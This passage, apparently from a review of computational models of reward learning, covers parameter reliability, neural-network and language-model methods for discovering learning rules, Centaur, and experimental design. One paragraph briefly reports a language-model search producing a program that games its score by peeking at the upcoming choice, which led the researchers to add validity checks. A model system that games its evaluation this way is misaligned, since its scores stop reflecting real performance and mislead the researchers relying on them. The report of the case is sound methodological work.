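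Predicting people's later choices tests more directly how much the estimates reveal about an individual. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' slot-machine task, people's own earlier parameters predicted their later choices better than other people's parameters did, but not significantly better than the group average. On average, the model gave the person's actual choices a probability of 42 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In the gambling task, people's own parameters predicted their choices better than the group average did. The learning model used for the slot-machine task may therefore have captured mostly what the participants had in common.

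Some studies report higher reliabilities after fitting both sessions in one model that also estimates the correlation between them. In the slot-machine task, this raised Mkrtchian and colleagues' figure for the punishment learning rate from 0.63 to 0.85. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks, and the average reliability rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Schaaf and colleagues saw no improvement in their two-option task. The higher figures are useful for judging whether a trait is stable, because they allow for the uncertainty in each estimate. But they measure how strongly the underlying values correlate across the group, so the estimate for any one person can still be poor.

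### Does a person have one learning rate?

So far we have assumed that each person has a learning rate to measure. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, using data from 291 people aged 8 to 30 who did three learning tasks in one session.

| Task | Average learning rate after good outcomes |
|---|---|
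| Learn which flower each of four butterflies prefers, with feedback that is sometimes misleading | 0.22 |
| Find which of two boxes holds a coin, when the correct box sometimes switches | 0.77 |
| Learn which key goes with each picture, with reliable feedback | 0.07 |

The same people's fitted learning rates fell in largely separate ranges in the three tasks. The rates varied more between tasks than between people, so the task would predict someone's learning rate better than their identity would.

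Some of this difference comes from the models. The model for the picture task, for example, includes working memory, which accounts for some of the learning that would otherwise be attributed to α. People also have good reason to learn faster when the correct box keeps switching. A person's rule for adjusting their learning rate to the situation might be more stable than the rate itself. In the model discussed earlier, for instance, a surprising outcome raises the rate. Someone who always followed that rule could still have a low α in one game and a high α in another.

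But people who learned faster in one task did not consistently learn faster in the others, although we might expect them to if people differed only in how strongly they followed such a rule. Learning rates after good outcomes were correlated between the butterfly task and each of the others, but not between the box task and the picture task. The researchers could compare learning rates after bad outcomes only between the box and picture tasks, where they were slightly negatively related. Learning quickly from bad outcomes went with better performance in the picture task, where a bad outcome always meant a wrong answer, and worse performance in the box task, where even the correct box was sometimes empty.

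To check whether poor measurement could explain these results, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who kept the same parameters in all three tasks. The parameter estimates from the simulated data agreed across tasks as expected. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, the real participants' estimates agreed less than the simulated ones.

Choice consistency carries over between tasks slightly better. In Pike and colleagues' full sample of 548 people, the strongest correlation in consistency between two tasks was 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Learning rates didn't agree across tasks, but this is weak evidence because only two tasks had them, and one of those tasks was very unreliable. Consistency also depends on the situation. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* found that the fitted β fell when the experimenters made outcomes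 noisier.

### Real change or noise?

Even within one task, a person's parameters seem to drift. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) had 90 people do seven tasks every week for 12 weeks and report their mood and activities. Reliabilities ranged from 0.49 to 0.99 across 19 parameters. Reliability was 0.90 for the learning rate in a task where people learned when to press a key and when to hold back, but only 0.49 for the weight people gave to the difference in value between the machines in a two-machine task.

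These figures are higher than those in most other studies, partly because the model grouped sessions by person and pulled each week's estimate toward that person's own average. When the researchers treated all sessions as unrelated, most reliabilities fell into the poor range. Pulling estimates toward a person's own average preserves what is distinctive about that person better than pulling them toward the group average, but it requires many sessions and can hide real changes from week to week.

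Schurr and colleagues argue that much of the remaining variation is real. When they simulated people whose parameters never changed, the same method gave nearly perfect reliabilities. They also found that practice affected almost every parameter and mood was related to three, all of which concerned how consistently people chose or how much they explored.

Schaaf and colleagues make a similar argument. In their two-option task, simulated people with fixed parameters had reliabilities of 0.62 for learning from gains and 0.86 for learning from losses. For real people, both were 0.22. In an exploratory analysis, people who felt more stressed learned faster from losses, and happier people learned more slowly from them. They found no such relationship with mood in the reversal task.

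These simulations rule out the noise we would expect from people who followed the model exactly, but not misspecification. Suppose someone always uses the same mixture of memory and habit, and we fit the delta rule to their choices. The best-fitting α could change between sessions because different outcomes bring out different parts of the mixture, even though the person hasn't changed. Schaaf and colleagues also mention that people might switch strategies during the task, for instance by settling on one option and no longer learning.

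A measure of someone's behavior can be much more reliable within a session than between sessions. In Waltmann and colleagues' second session, how often people chose the better card on odd trials correlated at 0.84 with how often they did so on even trials. Between sessions a week apart, the reliability of the same measure was only about 0.4. Something changed between the sessions, although it might have been the player's luck, which affects odd and even trials alike. By contrast, people's tendency to switch after a loss was about as reliable across the week (0.77) as within the session (0.70). Some features of how a person responds to outcomes therefore seem to last at least a week, even if others don't.

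Low reliability alone is weak evidence of real change. *Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* tested people with and without a supplement of tyrosine, from which the body makes dopamine. The tendency to repeat choices correlated at 0.65 between the two conditions, but β didn't correlate at all. The paper's interpretation is that β depends on a person's current state. But changing everyone's β by the same amount wouldn't have lowered the correlation. The supplement would have had to affect people very differently, and inaccurate estimates of β could also explain the missing correlation.

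Both explanations are probably right to some extent. The effects of practice are unlikely to be just noise, because they go in a consistent direction across many people. But Schurr and colleagues acknowledge that practice and mood left a large part of the variation in most parameters unexplained, including most of the variation in the learning rate in their key-pressing task. The unexplained part could be measurement error or real changes whose causes nobody recorded.

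Practice also limits how much we can gain by collecting more data. To get 1,000 choices in the spaceship task, we might need five sessions of 200, and the person could change between them. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, average sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and another three days later, while the learning rate for rewards fell. Both then stayed fairly steady. We could discard the first session and pool the later ones, but then we would be measuring how the person learns in a game they already know.

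## Can flexible models discover the learning rule unaided?

Flexible models can often show that a standard learning rule is wrong, and they usually predict choices better than it does. But they rarely identify a single replacement, and most need far more data than one person provides.

The earlier comparisons required researchers to write down every candidate rule in advance, so the models could be misspecified if the true rule was not among them. A flexible model lets the data shape the form of the rule as well as its parameters. Some methods are designed to infer the update, or how each experience changes the learner. Others search for any compact model that predicts the choices, and researchers then try to work out how it does so.

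### Errors that make a mouse worse

Methods that infer the update grew out of the work of Ashwood and colleagues on mice learning a task from scratch. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen, and a thirsty mouse gets water if it turns a wheel the correct way. Let s be the strength of the pattern, from −1 for a clear pattern on the left to 1 for a clear pattern on the right. The chance that the mouse chooses right is

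P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ws + b)))

The weight w is how strongly the mouse responds to the pattern, and b is its bias toward the right. An untrained mouse has a w near 0. A mouse with w = 3 and no bias would respond correctly to a clear pattern 95 percent of the time.

Learning is then a change in w and b. Ashwood and colleagues tested versions of REINFORCE, a standard rule from machine learning, in which w changes after each choice by

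α(r − B)(1 − p) × (s after choosing right, −s after choosing left)

Here r is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for an error, p is the probability that the mouse would make the choice it did, and B is an adjustable baseline. Suppose an untrained, unbiased mouse with α = 0.1 sees a clear pattern on the right.

| Baseline B | Change in w after a correct choice | Change in w after an error |
|---|---|---|
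| 0 | +0.050 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | +0.025 |
| −0.5 | +0.075 | −0.025 |

With a baseline of 0, the mouse learns only from its successes, while with a baseline of 0.5 it learns equally from successes and errors. With a negative baseline, every choice becomes more likely to recur, including the wrong ones, so errors make the mouse's performance worse.

The baselines that Ashwood and colleagues inferred were often negative. Adding them produced most of the rise from 30 to 92 percent mentioned earlier, but that figure is less conclusive than it sounds because nobody can observe the weights directly, and the method uses the assumed learning rule to help estimate them. In simulations, separating learning from noise depended crucially on assuming the right rule. The best-fitting rule also varied between mice.

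### One mouse at a time

Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, fitted a more adjustable rule to each of 31 mice separately. They used different weights for patterns on the left, patterns on the right, the previous choice and the previous correct side, each with its own learning rate and baseline. Their method finds the parameters that make the mouse's choices most probable across many possible paths the weights could have taken.

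Most mice learned one side faster than the other, with no consistent preference for left or right across the group. The baselines were again negative on average. In a check that didn't depend on the model, Geadah and Pillow found that mice were less likely than usual to be correct just after an error. This isn't conclusive unless the comparison allows for the stage of training, because a mouse that simply improved with practice could show the same pattern. If it were right 50 percent of the time in the first half of training and 90 percent in the second, its overall average would be 70 percent. But most of its errors would come from the first half, so it would be right only 57 percent of the time after an error, even if errors had no effect on it.

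A negative baseline also doesn't identify a mechanism. Geadah and Pillow connect it with forgetting and with an aversive reaction to errors. It could also reflect a habit of repeating choices, since the rule in the last row of the table strengthens every choice, and rewarded choices more. Or the mouse might find turning the wheel rewarding in itself. A mouse with no baseline, a learning rate of 0.15 and a reward for errors one-third as large as the reward for successes would make exactly the same updates.

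The mice's choices during learning did help distinguish two rules that their choices after behavior had settled could not. Geadah and Pillow compared REINFORCE with a temporal-difference rule, which is related to the delta rule and learns a value for each side. They showed that the temporal-difference model's choice rule can be rewritten in nearly the same form as the equation for P(right), so both models can describe the same policy. But the models update that policy differently, and REINFORCE fitted the mice's learning better.

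They also let the learning rate drift during training. On average, it rose in mice on the standard training program, which introduces faint patterns gradually, and fell in another group that saw all the patterns from the beginning. But Geadah and Pillow point out that the learning rate and the reward are interchangeable, because the model multiplies them together. A mouse whose learning rate seems to rise may be learning faster, or it may have become thirstier and value the water more.

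This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to inferring an individual's learning rule from behavior without choosing the exact rule beforehand. It was possible because the typical mouse made about 12,700 choices over 22 days of training, over 60 times as many as a person makes in a 200-choice session. Even with that much data, the method could only adjust an equation whose general form the researchers had supplied.

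### Replacing the equation with a network

Liu and colleagues removed the equation for the update. They kept the same model of choice but used a neural network to calculate how w and b change. The method goes through a mouse's record one choice at a time:

1. The current weights and the pattern on the screen give a probability for each choice.
2. The method compares this probability with what the mouse actually did, and adds a penalty that is larger the less probable the choice was.
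3. The network takes the current weights, the pattern, the choice and the outcome, and calculates a change in the weights.
4. The method adds this change to the weights and moves on to the next choice.

At the end of the record, the method adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, then starts again from the first choice. The network never receives the correct weight changes, so it learns only from how well the updated weights predict later choices. A second version adds a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier trials, so an update can depend on a sequence of outcomes instead of only the latest one.

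Liu and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover known rules. When simulated animals learned by REINFORCE, the network reproduced the rule's main features. Updates were larger for clearer patterns, shrank as w grew, and didn't occur after errors. When updates also depended on earlier trials, only the recurrent version recovered that dependence. Both recovered rules were approximate, and the REINFORCE one became more accurate as the number of simulated animals increased from 10 to 1,000.

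The recovery depended on several things that researchers can't take for granted in a real learner:

- If the assumed starting value of w was wrong by 0.5, the error in the recovered rule doubled. If it was wrong by 2, the error was almost 12 times as large.
- Animals that started out favoring the wrong side were more informative than animals that started at chance, because their choices passed through the range near 50:50 as they learned.
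- In another simulated task, assuming the wrong model of choice increased the error in the learning rule by 62 percent. A flexible model of learning can therefore still go wrong because of an inflexible model of choosing.

They also proved that, in a very simple case, the error in an estimated update shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows. However, the data in the proof come from independent repetitions that all start with the same weight. Researchers can approximate this with many similar animals, but a person can start learning a given thing only once.

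### Twelve mice and a small improvement

Liu and colleagues then trained their networks on data from some of 12 real mice and predicted the choices of the others. The table gives each model's log-likelihood (higher is better). The last column converts this to the typical probability the model assigned to the mouse's actual choice, assuming every mouse contributed the full 10,000 choices.

| Model | Log-likelihood for held-out mice | Typical probability per choice |
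|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, baseline not allowed below 0 | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Network for the update | −60,360 | 60.5% |
| Recurrent network for the update | −59,892 | 60.7% |

Across all 120,000 of the mice's choices, the evidence that the recurrent network predicts better than REINFORCE is overwhelming, but its advantage per choice is so small that 200 choices would favor it by only about 3 to 1. Allowing a negative baseline in REINFORCE added only one degree of freedom, yet it improved the predictions more than ten times as much as replacing REINFORCE with the recurrent network.

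The networks found that the mice seemed to learn more after several rewards in a row, which the equation had missed. This effect was still detectable almost 30 trials after the rewards. The effect, the negative baseline and the difference between sides all appeared in each of three runs that started from different random settings, although the exact updates varied.

The effect of past rewards has at least two possible explanations. The learning rule might respond to recent success directly, which would make it a fixed rule with a memory. Or the mice might drift in and out of paying attention, and an attentive mouse would both earn more rewards and learn faster. In that case the learning rate would be changing, as it does in Geadah and Pillow's model. Liu and colleagues leave separating the two explanations to future work.

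The need to pool animals also limits what the method can reveal about individuals. When half of the simulated animals learned quickly and half learned slowly, the network recovered a rule in between that described none of them. Pooling can also create false effects, as in Wilcox's work on games, so Liu and colleagues checked whether mixing fast and slow learners could have created the apparent effect of past rewards, and found that it didn't do so consistently. They didn't rule out every other difference between mice, such as in how they forget.

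### Networks small enough to read

We could train a network to predict the next choice directly from what has happened so far, instead of inferring an update to a fixed model of choice. Large networks do this well but are hard to interpret. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) therefore uses networks with very few units, often one to four. Each unit holds one number that changes after every trial, much as Q(left) does in the delta rule.

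They fitted these networks to individual monkeys, rats and mice in three reward-learning tasks, and compared them with more than 30 established models. The tiny networks predicted choices better than every one of those models that tracked the same number of quantities. One or two units were enough for most animals in the simpler tasks, and adding more didn't help. The number of units needed is an estimate of how many separate summaries of the past an animal's choices depend on, which makes it a practical counterpart to Moore's minimal machine. The estimate may be too low, because a small dataset can't support a large network even if the animal keeps track of more.

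A network with one unit is easy to inspect because we can plot how each outcome changes the log-odds of a choice. Suppose a player's log-odds of choosing left move halfway toward 2 after each win on the left. They rise by 1 if they start at 0, by 0.5 if they start at 1, and not at all if they start at 2. On a plot of the change against the starting log-odds, these points lie on a straight line whose slope gives the learning rate. A curve would mean the learning rate depends on how strongly the player already prefers one side. Ji-An and colleagues used such plots to find that learning rates varied and that the tendency to repeat choices depended on the animal's current state.

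Networks trained on different parts of an animal's record made consistent predictions, and in simulations the best network had the same number of units as the model that had generated the data. These results are encouraging, but the simulations used familiar kinds of learners. When Liu and colleagues applied a tiny network to data from their mice, it predicted held-out choices only about as well as REINFORCE. Tiny networks may be better suited to animals that already know the task than to animals learning it from scratch.

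The tiny networks typically have 40 to 80 parameters for one or two units, compared with 2 to 10 for the usual equations. They needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal to outperform the established models. People in experiments usually provide fewer, so Ji-An and colleagues developed a two-stage method. They first trained a large "teacher" network on everyone's choices, labeled by who made each one. They then trained a tiny "student" network for each individual to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for that individual. For one mouse, this cut the number of choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

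They applied this method to three human datasets with 918 to 1,961 participants, who each made choices on 150 to 200 trials. The best student networks had 5 to 20 units and predicted better than the established models. But each student learned from the teacher's estimate of a person, not directly from that person's choices. If someone's choices contain little evidence about how they respond to a particular run of outcomes, the teacher fills the gap with what it learned from other people. As with shrinkage toward a group average, this improves predictions for most people but makes it hard to tell which features of a student network are distinctive of the person and which come from the group.

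### Replacing one part at a time

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) starts with a standard model of reward learning and replaces parts of it with neural networks that can represent almost any function. If replacing one part improves the predictions, the original equation for that part was probably wrong. If it makes no difference, the equation was probably good enough for the task.

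In the delta rule, Q(left) both summarizes past rewards from the left machine and determines how attractive that machine is now. In a large dataset of human choices, Eckstein and colleagues found that the models that predicted well needed memory variables separate from the values that drive choice. This agrees with the argument in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that a mixture of memory and habit can be mistaken for the delta rule.

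The hybrid approach makes it easier to see where a standard model fails, because only one part changes at a time. It is less useful for working out what should replace that part. If a network predicts better because it keeps more information about the past, it might be capturing the person's working memory, their sense of how quickly the payouts are changing, or both. Someone still has to interpret the network and propose a mechanism that could produce the same results.

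### Programs written by language models

A language model can propose mechanisms in a form that people can read. *Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior* (Castro, Tomasev et al., 2025) introduced CogFunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs that predict choices. The system keeps the programs that make the observed choices most probable. On reward-learning data from humans, rats and fruit flies, it found programs for each species that predicted choices better than the best existing models.

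In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) built DisCo, a similar system with additional checks on the programs. Each run generates 200 candidate programs. DisCo fits each candidate's parameters to the first half of a participant's choices and tests the candidate on the second half, with a penalty for extra parameters. It also removes parameters that seem redundant.

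The checks matter because some programs score well in useless ways. For example, one program raised the value of whichever option the participant was about to choose, then used that value to "predict" the choice. In a run without checks, the final program scored 37 on a task where valid programs scored about 220 (lower is better). An unrestricted search for good predictions can therefore produce a program that couldn't be a learning rule.

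Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on three human datasets, two of which involved reward learning. The first came from 548 people who played the spaceship game. The researchers ran the search five times from each of three starting programs. The table shows the average score on new participants and describes the best program from each starting point.

| Starting program | Best program found | Average score (lower is better) |
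|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Learns from rewards without planning, and values fade | 240.5 |
| Model-free learning | Learns from rewards without planning, and values fade | 221.2 |
| Model-free learning and planning | Combines both, values fade, and an unrewarded choice affects whether the player repeats it | 221.3 |

The two standard models used as starting points scored 257.9 and 255.2, so DisCo improved on both. All three of its best programs included fading values, which suggests that the standard models should include forgetting. But the search didn't settle whether people plan in this game. The best result included planning when the starting program did and lacked it otherwise, and the average scores were almost identical. The program with planning has five adjustable numbers instead of three, so the score penalizes it more heavily.

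In the runs that started with planning, people with higher estimated IQs tended to have higher planning weights, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.19. This is some evidence that the weight measures something real. However, people who score higher on IQ tests may also understand the instructions better, which could raise the weight.

A comparison with GeCCo, a second language-model system, gives another example of different mechanisms with similar scores. Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo and GeCCo from the same starting program for the spaceship game. The program DisCo selected kept the mixture of planning and model-free learning, while GeCCo's dropped it. When the researchers fitted and scored the valid programs on whole sessions, DisCo's averaged 384.9 and GeCCo's averaged 384.6. GeCCo's average covers only three of its five runs because the other two failed the validity checks.

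The second reward-learning dataset came from 386 people who each made 90 choices among three options, with the best option changing every 15 choices. The standard model, which has separate learning rates for good and bad news, scored 76.1. Starting from that model, DisCo's best program used a single learning rate and let the values of unchosen options fade, like the forgetful learner in the slot-machine example. It scored 70.3, but the other four runs scored about 75 or higher, so most runs did not find the system's best explanation.

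Starting from guessing worked more reliably. All five runs scored between 70.6 and 70.9, and the best program was the ordinary delta rule with one learning rate. The forgetting rule predicted somewhat better than the delta rule, but the penalty for its extra parameter canceled most of that advantage, so the two scored nearly the same.

These two rules explain differences between people in different ways. Under the forgetting rule, a person may be slow to adapt because they have forgotten what they knew about options they weren't choosing. Kwon and colleagues therefore predict that after the best option changes, people should take longer to switch to the new one if they haven't chosen it for a long time. A readable program is useful because we can work out what it predicts and look for cases where a rival predicts something else.

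### Does Centaur learn the way people do?

Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a much larger attempt to predict human behavior, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Each transcript described the experiment in ordinary language and contained one participant's whole session. Centaur had to predict each of the participant's choices from the instructions and everything earlier in the session.

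Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in almost every experiment. It also did well when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure or tested the model in a new domain. In some tasks, they let Centaur make its own choices and found patterns similar to those in people's choices. They also reported that its internal activity corresponded more closely to human brain activity after the extra training. They presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of cognition.

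Centaur's predictions change during a session even though its parameters stay fixed, much as in sequence models trained on records of learning. It may therefore have captured how people learn, although predicting someone's choices is easier than learning as they do, because their earlier choices already reflect what they have learned. Suppose a player has learned to choose the better of two machines 90 percent of the time. A program that always predicts a repeat of the player's last choice will be right 82 percent of the time without using any information about rewards. If the program played by itself, repeating its own last choice with probability 0.82, it would in the long run choose each machine half the time.

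In 2025, Sabrina Namazova and colleagues examined whether Centaur could stand in for human participants. They concluded that it predicted people's choices well, but that the behavior it generated on its own differed systematically from human behavior. This distinction matters for studying learning because a model that generates its own choices also creates its own history, and small errors can take it into situations that people rarely reach.

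Two other critics, Wei Liu and Nai Ding, replaced the task instructions given to Centaur with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions, though it predicted best when those instructions were intact. It seems to have relied partly on patterns in the transcripts that it could use without understanding the task. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory. It could recall 256 digits, while people can usually recall about seven.

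In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) returned to the spaceship game to test whether Centaur's success was distinctive. They gave other language models information about the game's structure but didn't train them on people's choices in it. Some of these models fitted human behavior about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the differences were not statistically significant. Models without Centaur's extra training could also match human brain activity to a similarly high degree.

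Da Pelo and colleagues argue that inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like results is a fallacy, because many mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Their experiments support this, since good predictions in the spaceship game evidently don't require training on how people play it. But the experiments don't show that Centaur's way of learning differs from ours. Several models could match people in one game because they have all learned something true about how people play, or because the game is too simple to reveal the models' differences.

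The objection that Centaur works differently inside also matters less if the goal is to predict behavior. If Centaur behaved exactly as a person would after every possible history, it would predict that person perfectly, even though it would be a poor explanation of how the brain learns. The tests with altered instructions and long lists of digits are more damaging to its use for prediction, because in them Centaur and people behaved differently after the same history.

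Centaur can still help researchers find better explanations, even if its internal workings don't resemble a person's. Binz and colleagues used it to find choices that Centaur predicted well but a simpler model predicted badly, which showed that the simpler model was missing something predictable. They then revised the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur, while keeping it easy to understand.

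### What fills the gaps

Comparing an equation with a flexible model is a good test for misspecification. If the flexible model has enough data and still predicts no better, the equation is probably adequate for the kinds of history in the record. If it predicts much better, the equation is missing something. Researchers found the negative baselines, the fading values and the separate memory variables by letting models depart from standard assumptions, and these findings are more credible because more than one study reported similar results.

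A flexible model still requires assumptions about histories that nobody has observed. If a player stays with the left slot machine for a whole session, the data contain no evidence about how the player would choose after leaving a machine that had some value to them. A network trained on that session will still produce a probability for that case, which will depend on the network's design and training. Liu and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to favor smooth functions when the data don't determine the answer, and they say it is unclear whether this tendency suits every kind of learner. An equation also requires an assumption about unobserved histories, but the assumption is written out, so we can read and dispute it.

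More flexible models also make ties more common, because they can represent more of the mechanisms that fit. In the spaceship game, a search restricted to either planners or model-free learners would have found only that kind. DisCo could consider both and found good programs of each kind. Reporting both describes the evidence more accurately than naming a single winner, but it doesn't tell us which program a particular player is following.

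## Which further observations would narrow the answer?

Well-chosen experiments would narrow the answer more than a longer record of ordinary life. Response times, people's own reports and recordings of brain activity can also help, because they sometimes differ between people who make the same choices. But interpreting each one requires further assumptions, and none can show how the same person would have turned out if they had lived a different life.

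### Why the inputs have to vary

Engineers face a similar problem when they work out how a system responds to its controls. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) analyzes a simple system with two unknown parameters, in which each output depends on the previous output and the previous input. If the input never changes, an engineer can estimate only the ratio of the steady output to the input, and many pairs of parameters give the same ratio. If the input rises and falls in a regular wave, the engineer can determine both parameters. Engineers call an input "persistently exciting" if it varies enough to determine the parameters.

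The delta rule is a system of this kind. Multiplying it by β gives

βQ ← (1 − α)βQ + αβr

If the left machine pays out every time, r is always 1 and βQ settles at β, whatever α is. This is why ten wins followed by three failures separated the original player from the steady player so well. The long run of wins mostly revealed β, and the failures then revealed α.

More complicated systems need more variation. For systems that switch between several modes, *On the notion of persistence of excitation for linear switched systems* (2011) gives a condition that requires every subsequence of inputs to occur infinitely often, which no human life comes close to meeting. But *High Effort, Low Gain* (2025) shows that it is enough to excite the parts of a system that are still uncertain. To find out whether someone plays the piano for praise, we have to vary the praise but not their diet.

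Ordinary life often doesn't provide even this limited variation. People tend to keep doing what works, and they choose many of their own experiences. If someone avoids dogs, we rarely see how they respond to a friendly one. When life changes, several things often change together. A new job can bring a different salary, different colleagues and a longer commute, so we can't easily tell which of them affected the person's behavior. An experimenter can change one thing at a time, or create a situation the person would never otherwise have encountered, as in the salt experiment.

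### Choosing the next task

An experimenter also has to decide what to change. In optimal experimental design, a researcher simulates how each candidate learner would behave in each possible task, then picks the task expected to reduce uncertainty the most. The usual measure is

expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing the choices

Researchers often measure uncertainty in bits. If two candidates are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and it falls to 0 once we know which is right.

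Suppose a player is either the Bayesian with a Beta(1, 1) starting belief or the delta-rule learner with a fixed rate of 1/3. Both start with an estimate of 0.5 for each machine and have β = 5. We ask the player to play the left machine eight times, and we control the outcomes. The player then chooses freely between the left machine and the right one, which they haven't tried.

| | Win and failure alternate | Four wins, then four failures |
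|---|---|---|
| Bayesian's estimate of the left machine | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-rate learner's estimate of the left machine | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Bayesian's chance of choosing left | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed-rate learner's chance of choosing left | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Probability of a fixed-rate learner if the player chooses left | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Probability of a fixed-rate learner if the player chooses right | 0.55 | 0.63 |
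| Expected information gain | 0.010 bits | 0.093 bits |

Both sequences contain four wins and four failures, but the second is about nine times as informative. We would need just over 100 independent repetitions of the first sequence to expect evidence of 20 to 1, but only 10 to 12 of the second.

The second sequence is better only for telling these two candidates apart. A Bayesian who suspected someone had changed the machine would also lower their estimate after four failures in a row, and could look much like the fixed-rate learner.

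### What designed tasks have achieved

In simulations, a task designed to distinguish between learning models can greatly improve model recovery. Melinscak and Bach (2020), in *Computational optimization of associative learning experiments*, simulated individuals learning which signals predict an outcome such as a shock. They compared the delta rule with a Bayesian extension, starting with a standard procedure called backward blocking. Signals A and B first appear together before a shock, and then A appears alone before one. Under the delta rule, the response to B doesn't change in the second stage, because B is absent. The Bayesian learner attributes the earlier shocks to A and responds less to B.

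The simulated procedure presented only A and B together and then A alone, and the two models responded very similarly to these trials. Model comparison picked the right model 59.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A computer-optimized task that used the same signals in different proportions raised accuracy to 99.8 percent. In a comparison of four models, optimization raised accuracy from 59.7 to 94.8 percent. The optimization required only vague knowledge of the models' parameters.

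The benefit for estimating a learning rate was smaller. The optimized task, which changed the chance of a shock more often than the standard task, gave a smaller error in about 59 percent of comparisons, where equally good tasks would give 50 percent. Melinscak and Bach also found that slow learners need longer stable periods and fast learners need more frequent changes, so the best task depends partly on the learning rate we are trying to measure.

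Some tasks provide no useful information about a given question. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated players who planned one, two or three steps ahead. The players paid to reveal rewards hidden in a branching tree, then chose a path through it. When the tree was two steps deep, the researchers could identify how far ahead a player planned only 33 percent of the time, no better than guessing. With trees three to six steps deep, accuracy was between 60 and 72 percent. The deeper trees usually provided more information in total, but shallower ones provided more per click.

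Experts can't always find the best task by intuition. Melinscak and Bach cite *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018), in which experts in economics and behavioral science recommended a version of a game that was more expensive and less informative than the one a computer chose.

Designed tasks have also helped with real people. In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning*, Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2023) had 326 people play three slot machines in five blocks of 30 plays. To separate three models of how people explore, they used machine learning to choose how often each machine paid out: 0, 0 and 60 percent of the time in one block, and 100, 100 and 0 percent in another. When two machines always pay, rewards can't explain why someone switches between them, so the choices show whether the person prefers repetition or variety.

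The optimized games left less uncertainty than the conventional ones about which model best fitted each person and about that person's parameters. This doesn't prove the conclusions were more accurate, since nobody knows how the participants actually chose. One model, in which people usually pick the machine that seems best but also tend to repeat or avoid their last choice, was the best fit for 45 percent of people in the optimized games and only 14 percent in the conventional ones. The difference may arise because people use different strategies when payouts are reliable, or because all three models are wrong.

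Language models can now run the whole cycle of proposing experiments for which two theories make different predictions, testing people online and revising the weaker theory. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over ten such experiments with 250 people, the best theory's mean squared error in predicting how often people chose each option fell from 0.093 to 0.0097. Participants chose between products using expert ratings, so the task concerned how people weigh evidence, not how they learn. Each experiment also tested new participants instead of following one person.

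To study one person efficiently, researchers would choose each task based on that person's earlier answers. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) provides a practical way to do this in real time. Valentin and colleagues warn that participants may notice the task adapting to them and behave differently. A wrong set of models can also mislead researchers more than it would if the tasks were fixed in advance, because the models determine which task comes next.

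### Response times

Response times can help to separate two reasons why someone chooses consistently. In the model that *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* uses, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and evidence builds faster when the options differ more in value. Let k be the speed at which evidence builds for each unit of difference in value, and let d be the distance between the boundaries. If the person starts midway between them, the log-odds of choosing the better option are

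k × d × (difference in value)

The β in softmax therefore corresponds to k × d. A hasty player with k = 2 and d = 1 chooses each option with the same probability as a careful player with k = 1 and d = 2. When the options differ in value by 0.5, both choose the better one with probability 0.73, but the hasty player takes 0.23 seconds on average to accumulate the evidence and the careful player takes 0.92.

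We still can't tell from response times how much a payout is worth to someone, because doubling its worth and halving k would leave both the choices and the times the same.

Response times also help with estimating learning rates, because someone who keeps choosing the same machine may do so faster as its value rises. Ballard and McClure (2019), in *Joint modeling of reaction times and choice improves parameter identifiability*, calculated that fitted learning rates are so noisy that a researcher looking for a correlation of 0.3 between learning rate and another trait would need roughly 136 participants, instead of the 85 a standard calculation suggests. Including response times made learning rates substantially easier to recover. Combining response times with prior assumptions about the parameters helped in simulations but interfered with the improvement in real data, where those assumptions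 may have been wrong.

The extra information can change a clinical conclusion. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* found that people with schizophrenia learned more slowly from rewards. An earlier analysis of only the choices in the same data had missed this difference. The combined model also accurately predicted behavior in a later test phase that the researchers had not used to fit it.

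### Asking people what they expect

Self-reports can help resolve an ambiguity that response times leave open. The keen player and the reluctant player who expected the worst make identical choices after every history. If we asked both before their first play how much they expected to enjoy the game, their answers should differ.

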